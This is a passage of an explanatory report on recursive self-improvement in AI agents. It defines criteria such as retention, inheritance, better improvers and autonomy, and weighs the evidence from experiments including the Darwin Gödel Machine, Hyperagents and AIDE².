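The bounded-search view of self-rewriting agents, if right, does not make rapid AI progress unlikely. Chen and colleagues point out that none of the limit results restricts what bounded self-improvement can achieve when people choose its direction. AlphaEvolve, for example, searches against fixed scores, and its results include faster routines for matrix multiplication and better scheduling in data centres. Google fed both back into the infrastructure it uses for its AI work.

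Anthropic's figures suggest a wider effect. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, the company's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and staff in an internal survey typically estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic says these numbers probably overstate the gain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an outside assessment by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously had in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI assistance added about 0.8 years of progress that year.

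That estimate warrants caution. Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before a planned stock-market listing and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate also concerns AI assistance in a company full of researchers, so it doesn't show that agents editing their own scaffolds produce compounding gains.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have used models to help build the next generation for years. He says attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor improvements without big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replies in the same article that the process speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people.

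How much AI research speeds up depends on what people still have to do. Suppose choosing problems and judging results take up a quarter of the time in a research project, and AI comes to do everything else instantly. The project then runs four times as fast, and no improvement in the automated part can make it faster. A bounded loop like this wouldn't accelerate without limit, but a fourfold increase in the pace of AI research would still leave developers and governments far less time to test each new system before the next one arrived.

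## What a system must do to count as recursively self-improving

The dispute about self-rewriting agents is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, classified 114 studies of AI systems that propose changes and keep some of them. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 36 claim only that the final system performs better than the first one, 28 claim at most that gains build up over successive rounds, and 26 claim that the system became better at making improvements. In 13 of the 90, the system improves something other than itself. These counts are approximate, because a language model did most of the classifying and people who rechecked a random sample overturned about a fifth of its initial classifications.

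### The criteria from weak to strong

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, divide a system into a learner x, which does the tasks, and an improver φ, which selects experience, turns it into changes and decides which changes to keep. In round t, with experience Dₜ, the two develop as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

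U is the step in which the current improver updates the learner, and R is the step that revises the improver. In a self-rewriting agent, x is the task agent, and φ is the meta agent plus the outer loop. The same code can belong to both x and φ.

Two more quantities make the criteria precise. J(x) is the average score of learner x on new tasks with a fixed budget per task. G(x, φ) is the average rise in J(x) when improver φ works on x with a fixed budget.

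| Criterion | Precise statement |
|---|---|
| Better output | q(y′) > q(y), where y is the first answer to a task, y′ the revised answer and q its quality |
| Retention | J(xₜ₊₁) > J(xₜ) |
| Inheritance | φₜ₊₁ ≠ φₜ, the system made the change, and φₜ₊₁ makes the next update |
| Better improver | G(x, φₜ₊₁) > G(x, φₜ) for the same x and the same budget |
| Acceleration | G(x, φₜ₊₂) − G(x, φₜ₊₁) > G(x, φₜ₊₁) − G(x, φₜ) > 0 |
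| Autonomy | hₜ = 0 in every round, where hₜ is the number of decisions that people make |

Han and colleagues use four levels of evidence: better output (L0), retention (L1), inheritance (L2) and a better improver (L3). They record autonomy separately.

### Better output and retention

A coding agent that drafts a fix, sees a test fail and rewrites the fix has improved its output. If it then discards everything it learned, it starts the next task no better than before. Few researchers call this recursive. Only 4 of the 90 studies describe systems that do nothing more. Whether the output has improved also depends on what is measured. In a literary translation study described in a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, nine language models revised their own drafts. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original.

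Retention requires the gain to survive a reset and help with later tasks. A rising score during the search doesn't establish this, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng show with a calculation. Suppose a system tests 99 changes that make no real difference and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Because test scores vary by chance, the system will accept 4.2 useless changes on average. If these chance errors are normally distributed, its score will appear to rise by about 2.5 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but the scores of agents that attempt the same tasks share some of the same error, so the effect in a real run may be much smaller.

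Researchers can rule out overfitting to the tasks used in the search by testing the final system on other tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed such a test when its gains on SWE-bench carried over to Polyglot.

Researchers also need to ask whether the system would have performed as well if the same money had been spent without retaining any changes. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic scaffold search did not consistently beat giving a model more computation per task. Only 33 of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sample gave their system and a simpler alternative the same budget.

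### Inheritance

A system can keep and build on its changes for many rounds without changing how it makes them. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. The model ran each program, studied the failures and wrote a new version from the old one. Revising the previous version gave a better program than starting again in all eight controlled comparisons, but it beat the best of several fresh attempts in only five of the eight. Bai and colleagues call the method "Skill-RSI", but they write that the recursion is "over the artifact, not over the author". Because the model's weights, prompts and diagnostic procedure stayed fixed, they do not claim that the system got better at improving programs.

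Inheritance requires a retained change to affect how the system makes later changes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses roughly the same threshold for recursive self-improvement. Its definition covers any AI system that helps modify itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for further tasks and further improvement.

Han and colleagues make a distinction that rules out ADAS, though one could argue that ADAS qualifies because the scores of earlier task agents influence what the meta agent writes next. In their view, a system changes its procedure if it rewrites its reward code and trains with the new version, but not if it only collects more statistics as it runs. They count the rewritten reward code even if the program that wrote it stays fixed. By the same reasoning, the fixed outer loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't disqualify it, because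 its agents rewrite the tools that make the next edit.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates changes to the parts a robot uses for its tasks from changes to its improvement procedure, which it doesn't use while doing tasks. This distinction works for a robot with a separate training program but not for a Darwin Gödel Machine agent, which uses the same file editor to do tasks and to improve itself. Han and colleagues classify a component by what it is being used for at the time, which suits self-rewriting agents better.

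The main weakness of defining recursive self-improvement by inheritance is that a system can meet the definition while getting worse. When Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP with GPT-4, average performance rose over successive rewrites. With weaker models it fell, even though each version of the improver still wrote the next.

### A better improver

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set a stricter requirement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he defined recursive self-improvement in work from 2001 and 2007 as self-improvement that increases the system's ability to improve itself, not just its performance on tasks. He called it "non-recursive optimization" when one component optimises another, which describes ADAS well. Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), similarly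 separates modification, weak self-improvement and strong self-improvement. He considers only the last recursive, and the other two common and well understood.

Improvers have to be compared on the same starting system because some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If a run reaches A early and B late, the later improver appears eight times as effective as the earlier one, although the two are equally good. An improver may also get better while its gains shrink, because the system it works on has less left to improve.

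In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues ask for evidence of task gains, retained capabilities and improved update procedures, and don't consider repeated optimisation alone sufficient. Few studies supply evidence of improved update procedures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 4 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget.

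An improver could meet even this criterion by getting better at improving task agents, without getting better at revising itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether the new procedure teaches the learner better from the question of whether the improved improver improves itself. A good mathematics teacher isn't necessarily good at training mathematics teachers. The two skills are closer in self-rewriting agents, since editing a task agent and editing a meta agent are both programming, but whether skill at one carries over to the other is still an empirical question.

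### Acceleration

Suppose researchers take the improvers from three successive rounds and give each the same starting system and budget. The improvers raise the system's score by 5, 6 and 7 points, so each new improver beats the previous one by one point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reserve the word "compounding" for cases where that margin grows, as it would if the increases were 5, 6 and 8 points. They also want researchers to state the number of rounds covered and the total cost.

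People who say progress is "speeding up" often mean something weaker. If improvements stayed equally hard to find, a run with improvers worth 5, 6 and 7 points would also move faster each round. So two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether the process accelerates, because one is asking about the learner's progress and the other about the improver's.

Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that studies have not established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

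### Autonomy and changing the evaluator

Autonomy comes last in the table because the most demanding definitions require it in addition to the other criteria, but it doesn't really depend on them. A program that adjusts its own memory settings every night may need no human decisions and never get better at adjusting them, while a laboratory in which people approve every change could still improve at an accelerating rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the two separately in a model of a whole research organisation, which may still include human researchers. One quantity measures how much improvements in AI raise later research productivity, and another measures how far the development process runs as a closed loop.

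Full autonomy is also hard to define, since every AI system uses electricity, chips and data that people supplied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a looser standard, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements "with limited human direction". Anyone applying that standard has to specify how much of the work people still do and at which steps.

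Chen, Wang and Qu treat human involvement as one axis of their taxonomy. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment. A closed loop has no human review. The other axis is what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment, including the scaffold | 393 |
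| The model, through training on data or rewards it generates | 340 |
| The evaluator | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of the work falls in the human-on-the-loop category. The Darwin Gödel Machine does too, because test suites scored its agents automatically and Zhang and colleagues read through the logs.

The survey's main distinction is between "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Self-rewriting agents don't fit neatly into either category, because they change their own machinery but still have a benchmark as a fixed anchor.

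A system can arguably count as recursively self-improving without changing its evaluator. Good's argument requires machines that get better at designing machines, and a fixed measure could track that improvement, such as the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. A changing evaluator also makes progress harder to verify, because scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng classified, the system changes its own evaluator, and 8 of those report no fixed outside reference to check the changes against. The argument for requiring the evaluator to change is that a fixed benchmark eventually can't measure further improvement. That limits how far a loop can go, but it doesn't show that the loop isn't recursive.

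### The five-level scale

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan, Liu and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, ranks AI systems mainly by which decisions they make for themselves. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at Level 1 carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, and at Level 2 it chooses how to upgrade itself. Further up, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment, and at Level 5 it persistently refines the methods of improvement. A chatbot correcting one answer doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, because changes have to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems.

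Bai and colleagues place their robot programs at the first three levels. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place because it seems to meet part of Level 5, the top level, while missing a lower one. Its agents persistently change the code that makes later changes, but people chose the tasks the agents learn from, a choice that a lower level requires the system to make. The scale also doesn't require the refined methods to work better, so a system could reach the top level without meeting Yudkowsky's requirement.

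### How companies use the term

AI companies also disagree about the definition. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that some count any AI feedback on model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others require AI to do the work entirely on its own. The looser definition would include the long-standing practice of using models to help build their successors.

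Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "full recursive self-improvement" when discussing systems that can entirely build their own successors. The company says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, and people supervise that work, so it is a partial version by that standard. OpenAI also writes of "full RSI", which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not fully automated. Sakana AI, which announced a research group called the RSI Lab in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, describes its earlier systems as "practical milestones" towards the goal.

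*From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers a definition between these extremes. AI has to help produce better AI systems, and those systems have to contribute even more to research. People can take part, because "self" refers only to the structure of the process.

### Applying the criteria to four systems

| Criterion | STOP | ADAS | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better output and retention | Yes, with GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
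| Inheritance | Yes | No; the meta agent stays fixed | Yes, except for diagnosis, parent selection and archive upkeep | Yes, including diagnosis |
| Better improver | Mixed results from identical starting points | No; the meta agent stays fixed | Indirect evidence from the control run | Suggestive evidence from transfer tests |
| Acceleration | Not shown | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Autonomy | Within a run | Within a run | Within a run | Within a run |
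| Changes its evaluator | No | No | No | No |

The entries for a better improver partly follow Chen, Zhu and Zheng. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run tests whether letting the editor change over a whole run helps, not whether a later editor improves the same agent more than an earlier one does. In the Hyperagents transfer test, the task agent moved to the new setting along with the meta agent, so the two improvers started with different task agents.

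Several disagreements disappear once people agree on a criterion. The *Hyperagents* paper calls the Darwin Gödel Machine a practical instance of recursive self-improvement, while Zelikman and colleagues denied that STOP was full recursive self-improvement. Both statements can be true, because the first holds under the inheritance criterion and the second holds if the model itself must also improve. Peter Bentley's remark that self-improving programs are decades old is also correct if retention is enough.

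John Thickstun and a researcher named Yang, both quoted in Der Spiegel, disagree about whether autonomy is part of the definition of recursive self-improvement. Thickstun says a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for some time. Yang says it isn't genuine because people still choose which code to improve and have to check the results. Neither disputes that people use AI to write much of the code and still direct the work.

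Other disagreements are factual, and choosing a definition would not settle them. These include whether the later agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine run are better improvers than the early ones, and whether such gains would grow in a longer run with a stronger model. The most important criterion for the early-loop view is that the system produces a better improver. Inheritance is too weak a criterion, since STOP met it while getting worse, and acceleration is too demanding for what the view's proponents call a first, weak instance of recursive self-improvement.

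An agent could meet that criterion even if the bounded-search view is correct. It might become a better improver for ten rounds, by building itself a good editor and a reliable way to test its changes, and then run out of improvements that its frozen model could make. It would have improved recursively by Yudkowsky's definition, but its gains would have run out as the bounded-search view predicts.

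## Whether a better agent is also a better improver

Most experiments on self-rewriting agents measure how well an agent solves tasks and use that as a proxy for how well it improves agents. A benchmark score is fairly easy to obtain, whereas measuring editing skill requires letting an agent make many edits and testing every agent that results.

### The control with a fixed editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine never scores an agent on its editing. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents with higher benchmark scores are also better editors, and the support for this comes from their control run, in which the first agent wrote every change. If it made no difference which agent did the editing, the control run should have improved about as fast as the full system, but its gains tapered off after the early iterations.

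The full system's SWE-bench result in this comparison comes from a single run. Its score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the variation between runs is a bigger unknown. A lucky early edit, such as one that adds a good file editor, can account for much of a run's improvement, and a single run can't show how often that happens. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system reached similar best scores, so luck is a less convincing explanation there.

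On Polyglot, the best agent barely outscored the first when Claude, the model that did the editing, also solved the tasks. If the benchmark score measures editing skill, the best agent was hardly a better editor than the first, yet the self-editing system beat the control. Editing skill may have improved without raising Claude's score, in which case the score is a poor measure of it. Or something else may have produced the gap between the system and the control, which would make that gap weak evidence of better editing.

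At best, the agents got better at only one part of self-improvement, which was carrying out changes, because the o1 model proposed them.

### Scores of agents and of their descendants

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that a better agent is also a better improver by comparing agents with their descendants. They call an agent's capacity to produce good descendants "metaproductivity". The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both choose parents by benchmark score, but those scores correlated only weakly with metaproductivity, at between 0.27 and 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that edit their own improvement process, where the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants.

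The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the run ends. Nobody knows that value during the run, so they estimate it by pooling the test results so far:

estimate for agent a = (tasks passed by all agents in a's clade) / (tasks attempted by all agents in a's clade)

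Suppose agent A has passed 30 of 50 tasks, and its descendants have passed 45 of 150. Agent B has passed 20 of 50, and its descendants have passed 90 of 150. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would pick A nearly three times as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B, because its clade estimates, which pool each agent's results with its descendants', are 37.5% for A and 55% for B.

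For each agent, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + passes) and τ(1 + failures), counted over the agent's clade, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few results might be better than it looks, and its distribution is wide, so its agent can be chosen even without the highest estimate. τ grows during the run, which narrows the distributions and shifts the search from exploring to exploiting.

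The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a batch of tasks right away, and finishes the batch even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time and can choose any agent for the next test. It creates a new agent only when Nᵅ is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an archive of ten agents would grow only after 100 tests.

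Wang and colleagues also prove that a program with access to the true clade metaproductivity of every agent could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each self-modification uses one unit of budget, and that searching for proofs uses none. The real system has only the pooled estimate, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

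The clade estimate correlated with metaproductivity at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The effect on final scores was smaller. With GPT-5 mini as the base model, the best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks (56.67%), compared with 32 (53.33%) and 30 (50%) for the two earlier methods. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the new method needed 2.38 times fewer processor-hours. Wang and colleagues also report that, with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, the evolved agent matched the best human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked.

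### Why good descendants are not proof of good editing

The low correlations are evidence against the assumption that a high-scoring agent is a good improver, but clade metaproductivity doesn't measure editing skill either. A child inherits all of its parent's code apart from one change, so an agent can have strong descendants because it edits well, or because it has a sound design with an obvious flaw that any competent editor would fix. The clade estimate also has an advantage over the agent's own score because it uses results from existing descendants. It offers no information about a new, untested agent.

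The same ambiguity affects evidence that seems to support the assumption. Darzi and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of edited scaffolds and their parents and found that higher-scoring parents tended to have higher-scoring children. Inheritance alone would produce that pattern, even if every parent were equally good at editing.

Darzi and colleagues also compared ways of choosing parents, with twelve runs per method. Huxley-Gödel selection scored higher than selection by the parent's own score in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. The largest gap was on Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 64.0% against 60.4%. Individual runs of each method there varied by about four points around the average. The comparison isn't a clean test of the two selection rules, because the score-based method used most of its budget to fit its prediction formula and then expanded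 only 24 children, while Huxley-Gödel selection expanded 144 or 176.

Edits can also improve without any change in the agent that writes them. In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel designs, an agent sees the record of one failed attempt at a task before it modifies itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare two records, either of its own attempts at two different tasks or of its own and another agent's attempts at the same task.

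Their mathematical model shows why this should help. Treat a scaffold as a list of parts, some of them faulty, and suppose a task fails if any part it depends on is faulty. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

p = s × (share of suspected parts that are faulty),

where s is the chance of repairing a faulty part after choosing it. If a failed task depends on four parts and one is faulty, an editor with s = 0.8 succeeds with probability 0.2. A second failure may point to the same fault and share only two of those four parts. The probability then rises to 0.4, although the editor's skill hasn't changed. The model assumes that the two failures do have a common cause.

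Liu and colleagues kept the base model frozen and used this method to raise the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, the figure Darzi and colleagues cite. People designed the comparisons, and the agents can't alter them. Faster gains from one system to the next may therefore reflect researchers improving the outer loop rather than agents becoming better improvers.

### How hyperagents work

To isolate skill at improving agents, researchers have to give different meta agents the same task agent to improve. This is awkward with the Darwin Gödel Machine because one program is both the meta agent and the task agent. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues keep the two as separate parts of one editable program, so they can swap one without changing the other.

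The first hyperagent is simple. Its task agent passes the task to the model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. There is no fixed diagnosis step, so the meta agent has to decide what to change.

Each method was run five times. On Polyglot, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. These gains are about the same size as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so in programming an editable meta agent did about as well as a diagnosis step that people had written for the purpose.

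Two other tasks were chosen because skill at them shouldn't carry over to editing code. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, a goal that favours jumping.

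| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unmodified | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The second row shows the fixed-editor control again, this time with five runs. Hyperagents beat this control on both tasks by statistically significant margins, but their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The evolving meta agents thus did work that people would otherwise have done, but did not clearly do it better.

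The paper-review scores make the gain look larger than it is. The first agent scored 0.0 because its replies weren't in the required format, so the scoring program couldn't read them. According to a note that one hyperagent stored during a run, one version accepted 94% of the papers and was still right 52% of the time. Almost any reviewer that produces readable answers would therefore get about half the cases right, and only the remaining 20 points or so reflect better judgement about papers.

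### Improvement@k and the transfer test

Zhang and colleagues measure improving skill with a quantity they call improvement@k. Take a meta agent M, a task agent A and a task. M may generate up to k new task agents, starting from A and building on its own results, but M itself never changes. Then

improvement@k = S(A*) − S(A),

where S is the score on test tasks and A* is the new agent that did best on a separate validation set. If two meta agents start from the same A with the same k, the one with the higher value is the better improver on that task. The measure limits the number of attempts but not their cost, so a meta agent that uses more computation per attempt has an advantage.

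The researchers tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject. They took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper review and robot rewards, and gave its meta agent 50 attempts at grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. No agent had worked on this task before. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts.

The hyperagents were selected for how much their descendants had improved on them, not for their own scores. Gains counted less if they took more generations to appear. This is similar to Wang and colleagues' clade measure. A good result therefore shows that a run can produce a better improver, but not that its highest-scoring agent is one.

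| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Transferred | First | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| First | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| First | First | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |

The two rows that start with the first task agent are the cleanest evidence so far that a self-rewriting system has produced a better improver. They have the same task agent, number of attempts and base model, and differ only in the meta agent. With five runs, a bootstrap interval for a median amounts to the range from the worst run to the best, so the worst run with a transferred meta agent gained 0.550, compared with 0.130 for the best run without one.

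Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 on the same task. This suggests that what they learned in those runs was specific to the tasks they practised on. The result doesn't settle whether the original system becomes a better improver in programming, because the transferred agents came from the runs on paper review and robots.

The transferred meta agents had acquired tools for managing a long series of experiments. One hyperagent wrote a performance tracker that compares the average score of the last five generations with that of the five before. Another tool stores written conclusions. The agent used it to record that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine them. When a later change made the reviewer accept nearly everything, the agent recorded the mistake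 and planned a correction. A person could write such tools quickly, but the first meta agent had none, and they are useful for any task.

### The catch in the starting scores

Every starting task agent in the transfer test had a median score of 0.0, partly because, as in paper review, the output was in the wrong format. The first agent had no code to turn the model's reply into one of the permitted grades. An improvement of 0.620 therefore reflects both producing a readable grade and grading well.

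The results don't show how much each contributed, but the spread between runs offers a clue. With the first meta agent and a transferred task agent, the median gain was 0.100, but the best run gained 0.560, which is within the range of the runs with transferred meta agents. This would make sense if the main obstacle were getting readable answers, and a run that got past it then quickly gained most of the available points. On that reading, the transferred meta agents were much more reliable at finding the first fix and perhaps not much better at finding later ones. Making a broken program work is part of improving software, but continued improvement depends on a different skill, which is making a good program better.

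Another experiment avoids the format problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent ProofAutoGrader, a working task agent that people had designed for this benchmark. After 200 iterations, accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, while the average grading error fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. So the system could improve slightly on good human work. But Zhang and colleagues didn't report giving the first meta agent the same starting point, so the experiment can't show that the transferred one was better at this harder job.

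### Whether the advantage lasts

Zhang and colleagues also let the meta agents keep modifying themselves on the grading task. After 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (range 0.550 to 0.720), and runs that began with the first agent reached 0.610 (range 0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant.

The transferred agents made faster progress early on. Zhang and colleagues argue that the small difference at the end still matters, because improvements get harder to find as scores rise. That is reasonable, but we would also expect the lead to shrink if the first agent simply took longer to build the same sort of tools. If skill at improving compounded, a better improver should be able to build still better ones and pull further ahead. In this experiment, the slower starters nearly caught up, and both medians were below the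 human-designed grader's score of 0.670.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, is the clearest attempt to compare two improvers that both already work. It describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research. The agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as a model's accuracy, and keeps editing the program until it has used up a fixed budget. Its practice tasks include machine-learning engineering, optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and the design of other agents' scaffolds. These tasks are closer to improving an agent than ordinary bug fixes are.

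An outer agent proposes a rewrite of the research agent's code. The system runs the new version on every task and scores its solutions on data that the research agent never sees. It keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget per task, so a rewrite can't score higher just by using more resources.

In an eight-day run, the system tested 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The number kept is weak evidence by itself, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a run would keep 4.2 rewrites on average by chance alone, and these three runs averaged 4.3.

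Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide much better evidence. The final agent outperformed the original on all of them and matched or exceeded Weco's production agent. On one benchmark, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the practice tasks. The final agent and an earlier version from the 47th rewrite found the same family of improvements in all three attempts, while the original and the production agent found something comparable in at most one.

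The original agent always worked on its best solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent alternates between five strategies and reads a short summary of its history instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller on typical tasks. Another change fixed a scoring script that had crashed on all test cases whenever one failed. That fix may account for part of the rise in the hidden score, but it can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

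Despite the paper's title, the main run doesn't show an agent improving itself in the sense used here. Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites and never changed. Each successful version became the code that the production agent edited in the next round.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they called the "ignition test". They made the evolved agent from the 47th rewrite the outer agent and had it improve a copy of itself for 50 steps. For comparison, they had the production agent improve the same starting version for 50 steps. Across three runs each, the average final score was 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to conclude that either is the better improver.

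The final scores may be similar partly because the runs reached a ceiling. The main run finished at 0.778, so three sets of runs with different histories all ended near 0.78. If this search can't get much further with this base model and these tasks, final scores can't show which agent is the better improver, and speed would be a more informative measure.

The test was also hard to pass because the evolved agent had to beat the product of two years of engineering rather than its own ancestor. If the original agent would have done worse as the outer agent, the run did produce a better improver, about as good as the human design. Srikanth and colleagues didn't report trying the original agent in that role, and they say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

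### One step and many

The transfer test supports one step of an agent getting better at improving agents. It compares a run's first meta agent with a later one, which is much better at getting a new task agent to work. The two may be dozens of edits apart, and the test doesn't show whether the skill grew steadily over those edits or jumped when the agent acquired a memory. It also doesn't show that the later meta agent could produce a third that beats it on the same test, which a claim about many steps would require at minimum.

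The starting point also matters, because the first meta agent gained nothing in its median run and so had a lot of room to improve. Evidence about improvers that are already competent comes mainly from the ignition test, which found no clear difference, and from the continued runs on olympiad grading, where a large early advantage shrank to three points. With three to five runs on each side, these experiments could easily miss a modest improvement. The early-loop view therefore has only one demonstrated step, from a meta agent that mostly failed to one that worked.

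## What the "self" is: the scaffold, the model or the whole laboratory

All the gains in these experiments came from changes to the scaffold, the code around a language model. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A scaffold can improve itself, but in principle so can a language model, or a whole laboratory whose staff use its models to build better ones. Evidence about one may be of little use for judging the others.

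| Unit | What changes | When the loop closes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory and control code | The edited scaffold makes the next edit |
| Model | The weights | The retrained model runs the next round of training |
| Laboratory | Models, methods, hardware and ways of working | Better models speed up the research behind the next ones |

The experiments show that agents can keep useful edits to their scaffolds and build on them. In one case, a later meta agent improved new task agents much more than the first meta agent did.

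Improvement can be recursive without any program rewriting itself. In Good's argument, the machine that designs and the machine it designs can be separate. One model could write the training code for a second, and the second could design the chips that train a third. Each improvement only has to help whatever makes the next one. Chen and colleagues describe automated AI research as a field where improvement "compounds across systems, not within one".

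If the "self" is the whole laboratory, it is almost trivially true that an AI laboratory improves itself when its programmers use its models. Chip companies have improved themselves in the same way for decades, designing each generation of processors on computers that contain earlier ones, without causing an intelligence explosion. It is more useful to ask how much of a laboratory's improvement comes from the AI.

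### A-Evolve-Training

A-Evolve-Training, a system built at Amazon, post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model and came within 0.01 of the best human entry in a public contest (Shi, He and colleagues, *A-Evolve-Training*, 2026). NVIDIA runs the contest, in which everyone starts from the same Nemotron model and tries to make it better at logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden rule, such as how a string of bits changes, and then apply it.

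The researchers first prepared a working setup by hand, with the original model, the data preparation, the training code and the evaluation. The system then ran four rounds on its own:

1. Eight identical coding agents each receive a fresh copy of the setup. One leaves the training recipe unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore one kind of change, such as a different mix of data or a different training schedule.
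2. Each agent edits the code, launches the training, deals with crashes and records the scores.
3. A collecting agent compares the eight results, looks up the public leaderboard and fills in a report with fixed headings.
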